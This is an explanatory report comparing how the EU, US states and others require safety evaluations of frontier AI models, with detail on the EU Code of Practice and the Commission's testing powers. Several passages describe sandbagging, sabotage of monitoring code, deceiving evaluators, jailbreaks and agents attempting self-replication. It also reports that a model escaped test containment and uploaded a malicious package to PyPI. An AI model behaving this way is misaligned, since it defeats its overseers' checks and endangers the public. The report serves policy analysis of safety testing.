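# What the law requires of AI safety evaluations, and where countries differ

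## What a safety evaluation is, and what a law can ask for

An AI safety evaluation tests what a model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do, in order to judge the risk it poses. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software through which people use it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate new models before release, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also do so, by agreement with the companies. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

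Since 2023 governments have begun to write such tests into law. The European Union, China, South Korea and several US states have binding rules of some sort, while Britain and the US federal government rely on companies' consent. The rules differ a good deal, partly because "evaluation" covers several different exercises.

### Four kinds of test

The dominant method of safety evaluation is testing for dangerous capabilities, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Testers give the model questions or tasks from a field where skill could do great harm, such as virology or hacking, and score its answers, often against those of human experts. METR (2026), a non-profit that designs and runs such tests, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

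A score like that depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, extra tools, further training or the removal of safeguards. This work is called elicitation. In an early METR pilot, four software agents, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, attempted twelve tasks meant to show whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none managed to trick a university student into giving up login details. METR concluded that the agents were far from the ability it was looking for, but limited this conclusion to casual users without access to fine-tuning and acknowledged that better scaffolding might change it. So a law that requires "a test" without specifying the elicitation leaves the tester a lot of discretion.

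In red teaming, a group of people or an automated attacker looks for ways to make the model misbehave. When the target is the model's safeguards, meaning the refusal training and output filters that limit what it will do for a user, the typical attack is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. But their results vary with the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a search that finds nothing does not show the risk to be low.

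Uplift studies measure what happens when a person of ordinary skill uses the model, which neither exercise does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the change in a person's ability to carry out malicious tasks with a frontier model's help, compared with what existing public tools already allow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of the day, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

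Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. This shows no sign of uplift, but with only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis the team added afterwards estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

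So models of roughly the same generation could outscore most virologists on a written test and still fail to get novices through the laboratory work. Which result a regulator sees depends on which test the law specifies. The trial took eight weeks and required a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how the stronger models released since then would perform.

The remaining kind of test concerns the model's own conduct. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a review of AI regulation in 2024, distinguishes capability tests, which examine what an AI can do, from alignment tests, which examine what it would do. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists two behaviours to look for. "Sandbagging" is performing differently in a safety test than under real conditions, which makes the test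 invalid. "Undermining safeguards" covers deception and sabotage, such as planting vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. A test for the latter might give the model a programming task on its own monitoring software and then check the result for vulnerabilities. Alignment tests are the least developed of the four kinds, and models' growing ability to recognise when they are being tested weakens them most.

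### Evaluation and audit

In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer did what a law or its own rules require. The audit may not involve any new tests of the model. If a company promises to test every model for hacking skill before release and then ships one untested, an auditor can establish that from records and interviews. A company can also run every test it promised and still pass its audit with a dangerous model if those tests were poor.

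*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training compute. Evaluation measures the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit, as the paper proposes it, combines the two, with deep access to non-public information. Others use "audit" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts reviews by a company's own staff as audits, and Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that Anthropic called its deeper safety evaluations "audits". A statute's requirements therefore depend on the tasks it sets the auditor, whatever it calls the work.

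Brundage and colleagues argue for outside assessment because a developer decides whether its own product is too risky to sell while racing competitors to sell it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early. They also cite pre-deployment testing by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found safety issues that developers then fixed before launch. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

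*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. It distinguishes three levels of access, from "black-box" (the evaluator can query the model but has minimal information about it) to "white-box" (the evaluator has full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information).

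### Training compute as a legal line

Lawmakers have to decide which models a rule covers before anyone has tested them. Many use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The main thresholds are 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

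A provision of US Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the maximum.

In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP presumptively falls into the class with the heaviest duties. California and New York draw their line at 10^26 and add a revenue test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by a Washington think tank, shows what the factor of ten does. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two lines. These are an outsider's estimates, so the true counts are uncertain. (CSIS also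 expands the unit as operations "per second", which is a mistake here: the legal lines are totals.)

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it targeted, or more so. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. That definition tracks risk more closely, but nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until someone has measured its capability, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training starts. Some rules are a compromise. In the EU, for example, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also designate a model below the compute threshold.

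### What a law can demand

A legislature that cares about safety evaluations can make five separate demands, and can make any of them without the rest.

A law can require developers to run tests, but unless it also specifies which tests and how much elicitation, developers choose both. It can also require them to publish what they tested, usually through a safety framework, which is a company's written rules on which risks it tests for, what results count as dangerous and what the company does about them. CSIS found a published framework in all nine sets of rules it compared. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its behaviour, but it does not make a weak test stronger.

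Requiring developers to hire an outsider is more contentious. Legislators in California and New York included this requirement in drafts but later removed it, while Illinois kept it. A law can also let the state do the testing, but the state then needs a public body with the necessary staff, computers and access. Convergence Analysis doubted in 2024 that regulators had the expertise to do this.

Finally, a law can require someone to act on the result by adding safeguards, delaying the release or withdrawing the model. Without this requirement, a developer could in principle find something alarming, publish it and launch anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

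Six questions bring out how the regimes differ:

- **Whom does the rule cover?** It may be the makers of models above a compute line, the sellers of systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, or anyone who offers a chatbot to the public.
- **What must they test for?** Lists run from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and forbidden content.
- **Who runs the tests?** The developer, a hired outsider or the state.
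- **When?** Before release is the usual answer, but a company can use a model internally for months before that, and a finding can go stale as the product changes.
- **Who sees the results?** The public, a regulator in confidence, or nobody outside the company.
- **What follows from them?** Anything from a ban on release to no consequence at all.

### How the rules began

The United States made the first attempt at a national reporting duty for the most powerful models when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, or evade human control through deception. A model counted even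 if its developer released it with safeguards against such uses. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Companies had to report their training activities, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and their red-team results. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, to write guidance for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication, but the interim wording did not require them to run such tests. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order aims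 to expand "voluntary national security oversight", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and does not require licensing. Most of the US state bills still use the rescinded order's 10^26 threshold as their reference point.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments then announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung Electronics, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, commits them to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", and publish a safety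 framework before the next summit, in France. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

On paper, that addresses most of the five demands, including action on the result. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text provides no penalty. Companies' performance has been uneven. CSIS, which counts 20 signatories, cites two assessments. A public tracker gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. In a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

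A 2024 survey by Convergence Analysis found that many rules required risk assessments, mostly in loose terms, but that no major legislation used the AI-specific tests researchers were developing. In the United States, Biden's executive order directed agencies to build evaluation tools. The EU's AI Act, still a draft, included "conformity assessments" for high-risk systems. China required developers to file a security self-assessment with a state registry, but Convergence could not find out what it had to contain. Convergence blamed the state of the science, arguing that legislators could not mandate good tests that did not yet exist. Two years later, much of this is out of date. The EU AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. However, the EU's duty is worded so broadly that most of the detail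 is in a voluntary code.

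## The EU's duty on model makers to test

One short article of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not specify any tests. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies must comply with the Act but can decline the Code, so much of the debate about testing in Europe concerns the differences between what the two require.

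### Which models the duty covers

Article 51 of the Act creates the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises whenever the best models improve, and applying it requires measuring the model first. The article therefore adds a presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*, version of July 2026).

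The Commission can also add a smaller model to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This only partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that small models may be as dangerous as large ones, because the power covers only general-purpose models, which the Act defines as competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. A narrow model built to design proteins would probably not be covered, however dangerous its designs. The Commission must also amend the threshold if better algorithms or hardware make the present figure a poor guide.

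Under Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training compute in advance, so the notice can be due before the model exists. If a company fails to notify it, the Commission may designate the model anyway.

### Four duties and no named test

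Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the makers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing that they document. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

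The article does not specify which dangers to test for, what score counts as a failure or who runs the tests. It sets no standard for elicitation and does not require anyone to publish results. The term "systemic risk" does not narrow the duty much, since the Act's definition includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One company could conclude in good faith that its own red team and a few benchmarks satisfy the article, while another could conclude that it needs months of outside testing.

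Article 55 lets companies rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the article into ten commitments with appendices. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. However, the chapter's opening page states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

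The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines "state of the art" in a way that affects nearly every duty in the code. It defines best practice as whatever the makers of the models it covers accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond that. The required standard therefore rises only as the industry's methods improve.

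### One model, step by step

Suppose a company has signed the Code, plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and means to sell access to it in Europe. Its main deadlines come from Article 52 and the chapter:

| Point in the model's life | What the company owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission | Two weeks |
| After the notice | An approved safety framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release |
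| Framework approved | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | Five business days |
| Release | Model report to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| After release | Updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |

In its safety framework, the company sets out its risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and says whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter.

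During training, the company runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of compute. These tests do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations. The full assessment is due at least before release. Under the chapter, the company may proceed with development, use or sale only if it judges the risks acceptable. But a model kept for its own staff could go for months with only the lighter tests, unless their results prompt something more thorough.

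The full assessment starts with identifying the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, including the case where a model makes such weapons much easier to obtain.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
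- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must then look for other systemic risks in a much wider pool that includes major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power. The company itself decides whether any of these counts as a systemic risk of this model.

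The company writes scenarios for each risk. For biological risk, a scenario might describe a person with basic laboratory training using the model to build a virus. The company designs its tests using background information such as scientific literature, incident data and interviews with experts. The methods include question sets, red teaming and uplift studies, and some open-ended testing is mandatory, to catch behaviour nobody thought to look for. The company then uses the background information and test results to model how the scenario could unfold and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, but a single word such as "moderate" also satisfies the chapter, so two companies' estimates may not be comparable.

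The company then compares the model with its risk tiers. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. But the company chooses the tiers itself, and its choice can determine whether a model falls within one. For example, the models of 2025 did very well on written virology questions but showed no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory. A model like o3 would have reached a tier defined as "outperforms most virologists on a written test", while a model of the same generation could have fallen below one defined as "helps novices finish the laboratory work", even though both tiers are measurable and based on capability.

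The chapter offers some protection against companies setting tiers to suit themselves. A company must justify to the AI Office why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that users get round. The chapter does not specify how large the margin must be.

If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the company must act before it proceeds. It can hold the model back, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale, and it must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. Few rules on frontier AI require this much. However, the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, so it matters who inside it decides. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that part of the chapter, concentrates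 on the measure it considers most in need of clarification, which divides responsibility for risk into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). The chapter's example arrangement keeps the executive who monitors risk separate from those who run research and products.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office its model report, unredacted unless national security law requires cuts. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It gives the results of the relevant evaluations, describes how the company scored them and elicited the model's abilities, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples help readers interpret the scores by showing, for example, that a model scored low because it refused to answer rather than because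 it lacked the ability.

The company must revisit the report if something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better method of testing. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for full evaluations, beginning with scientific rigour. Results must be accurate in the test setting, be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. The glossary's examples of rigour include using large enough samples, reporting statistical power and excluding test questions from the training data. Statistical power would be a problem even for the laboratory trial of novices.

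The elicitation rule is the strictest part of the appendix. Testers must at least match the effort that the relevant attackers could make. If those attackers could retrain a model to remove its refusals, varying prompts alone does not meet the standard. Testers must also match the setting in which customers will use the model, including its tools and supporting software. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' published practices with this part of the Code. One practice it describes is varying how much computation a model may use on a cyber task.

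Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them. The glossary's definition of deception includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms when it detects an evaluation. The chapter suggests inspecting the model's written reasoning and using techniques that measure or reduce its ability to evade oversight. It does not require any specific method, and no tester can yet guarantee that a model has shown everything it can do.

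The more a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must try to break them, for example with jailbreaks or further training. A company that argues its model could help with a harmful task but will refuse must therefore do much more red teaming than one that argues its model lacks the ability.

Testers need qualifications in the field of the risk, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work. They also need access, as appropriate, to the model's internal signals, its raw output scores, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Some developers have a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. A tester who has only the public version may end up measuring how often the model refuses instead of what it can do.

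Such access is itself a risk, and the chapter requires companies to secure the evaluations. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Anthropic has admitted that four of its models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

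The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for testers to have for most risks and methods. This is not a minimum, so a company could defend a shorter period, though it could not easily defend a few days.

### When a company can skip outside evaluators

All these standards apply to the company's own teams. Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management, and reach their conclusions free of its control. They must have expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The company must give them the same access, information and time as its own staff.

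One of the two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The exemption also requires that the company foresees no materially different way harm could occur and knows of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The company must allow a safety margin for what it does not know.

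Much therefore depends on which models can serve as a reference. A model qualifies if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. But any model already on the market when the chapter appeared can also qualify without such an assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", which is too generous, because the older models need not have been proven safe. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs named OpenAI's o3 as an example of these older models in a statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. A later OpenAI model that did no better than o3 on the biological benchmarks could in principle skip outside testing for biological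 risk, even though o3 outscored most virologists.

The exemption is narrow for flagship models, since companies release them because they are better than the last ones, but it is much wider for the models below them. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together (Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can rely on that work for the rest. This is reasonable, as testing all three from scratch would take up scarce evaluators' time for little benefit.

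The chapter requires a reference model from after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, but does not state plainly whether an assessment without its exempted parts is enough. If it is, an exempted model could become the reference for the next one, and a series of minor increases could add up to a large one without any outsider testing the result. The exemption also goes beyond the pre-release tests. If a model qualifies on every identified risk, the company does not have to update the model's report every six months or publish a summary of it.

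The other exemption applies when a company fails to find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not specify what pay or terms a company must offer, so a company might qualify after a half-hearted search. The company also decides initially whether a candidate is qualified.

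The AI Office has begun to narrow that discretion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 at which the Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office had selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience of high-quality evaluations, and experts from 19 took part. They asked for clarification on how to score financial independence, which is a difficult issue because the company being tested often pays the tester. Now that the regulator knows of 20 suitable organisations, a large company will find it hard to claim that there was nobody to hire, at least for the better-studied risks.

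Neither exemption is silent. The company must explain in its model report why the conditions hold, and the AI Office can disagree.

### Who signed, and what Meta must do instead

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are in the systemic-risk class, and many signatories make smaller models, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies have committed to testing. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined and that the US administration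 accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Refusing the Code does not release Meta from Article 55. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the company report the measures it has taken and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. If Meta had a model covered by Article 55 and used no outside evaluators, its gap analysis would show a gap at Appendix 3.5, and it would have to argue that another measure made up for it.

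Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to test their models throughout each model's life, because the Commission says it knows less about how they comply. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it promised to treat those that had not yet implemented everything after signing as acting in good faith. According to Bertuzzi, companies expected signing to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories can leave at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

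### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

The industry's main objection is that the Code exceeds the law it is supposed to explain. The Act's wording supports this objection on outside evaluators, because Article 55 mentions evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who does them. The Commission's workshop report, published in October 2026, described the involvement of external evaluators as set out in Article 55(1)(b), but that passage contains only the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The objection is weaker on testing during development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before release, but Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development.

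The chairs and vice-chairs describe their chapter as "a way of complying" with the Act, so companies are formally free to choose another. But the Commission suggests that companies that do so measure themselves against the Code, and it warns them to expect closer questioning, so the Code is a benchmark even for those that reject it. The article's words "state of the art" are a stronger basis for requiring outside testing. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already included outside tests for dangerous capabilities in their risk assessments before release. Regulators can plausibly argue that an evaluation without any outsider is no longer state of the art, and that the article therefore requires outside testing.

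Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the chapter's three chairs, argues that firms should not evaluate their own models. The conflict of interest is real, but the chapter only partly adopts his view. The company still chooses the evaluator, defines the risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must state in its model report whether and how the evaluators' findings informed that decision, but it may report that they did not.

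Providers partly define for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her claim is a little too strong for signatories, who must keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessments and give it to the AI Office on request, but it holds for the public, who have no right to see that record.

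### How much outside testing has come to light

The Code requires little public disclosure. Signatories must publish a summary of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the chapter does not require it to name the outside evaluators or describe their access. Signatories report those details to the AI Office. The public may therefore not know how much outside testing a company has commissioned.

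Companies have voluntarily disclosed some of this information. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' outside testing with the Code. Four had signed at least its safety chapter (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and four had not (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). The models compared, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now a year or more old. Naming an evaluator also does not prove that the evaluation was good, given the limits on access that Charnock and colleagues describe. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI gave its own account of how its safety work matches the Code.

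Clubic gives the dates on which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to two models in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and ENISA had access about a week later. Anthropic announced Mythos 5 in April, agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access and handed the model over in September. ENISA's work on Astra could not have influenced the launch, so it does not count towards the outside evaluation that Appendix 3.5 requires before release. It is closer to another duty in the chapter, which requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators may publish what they find, and the company cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Over time, the public may learn more from these findings than from the model reports.

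The AI Office evidently wants more information than it has. Its first formal requests, on 29 August 2026, included questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In late November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get the kind of access an employee has to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, including whether the access should extend to models that a company uses only internally, on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and who should grade the evaluators.

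## The European Commission's power to test models itself

Before August 2026, the Commission could examine a frontier model only if the developer offered access. In May OpenAI offered it access to a new model, which The Decoder identified as GPT-5.5 Cyber in *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Reuters reported in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not discussed access to its models. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, a spokesman said the Commission would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began.

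The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. It can now request information from a model's maker, test the model, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It would normally use these powers in that order, and the AI Office does most of the enforcement work. On its help page for the Act, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

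### Requests for information

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires a company to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company complies. For a model with systemic risk, this would include records of the company's own red teaming. The request must set a deadline and state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

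The Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". A model maker that ignored one would be taking a considerable risk, because Article 91 obliges it to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The Commission might well send a formal decision before fining anyone, however. The rules for AI systems do treat simple requests as optional. According to Mondaq, a company need not reply to one, though the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. The articles on models make no such exception.

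### What can trigger an evaluation

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a general-purpose model. It can test any such model to check whether the company complies with the Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, without first requesting information. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

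An investigation of systemic risk may follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a reproduction of the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 would have to agree.

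The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can investigate without one. An alert may mainly make inaction awkward, since more than half of the Commission's own advisers would have put their concern in writing. Information can also come from employees, through a whistleblower tool, or from customers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model and believe the model's maker has broken the rules.

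Article 92 does not require the Commission to test every model, to test any model before release, or to publish its results. It also sets no pass mark. The power is more like a tax inspector's than a medicines regulator's, because most models will reach customers on the basis of the company's own assessment.

### What access the Commission can demand

The Act itself mentions only access through programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, is much more specific. Access may extend to:

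- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system's state while a tester interacts with it, which the tester may inspect and modify;
- every level of access that the company's own employees have.

This goes well beyond the black-box access that, as Charnock and colleagues found, outside evaluators often have to accept. If a company's staff can use a "helpful-only" version of a model, the Commission can presumably request it too. With the weights, its testers could also retrain the model themselves, as the Code's elicitation rule can require.

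The company must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These minimums matter most for tests of AI agents, where one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model and a slow connection could use up the available time. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model on them.

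The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, or recruit others through an open call and keep a standing list. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible, because a strict ban would exclude many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models, who gained it by working for the developers. The developer can submit a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

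### Measures and fines

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to take three kinds of measure. It can tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation and copyright. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

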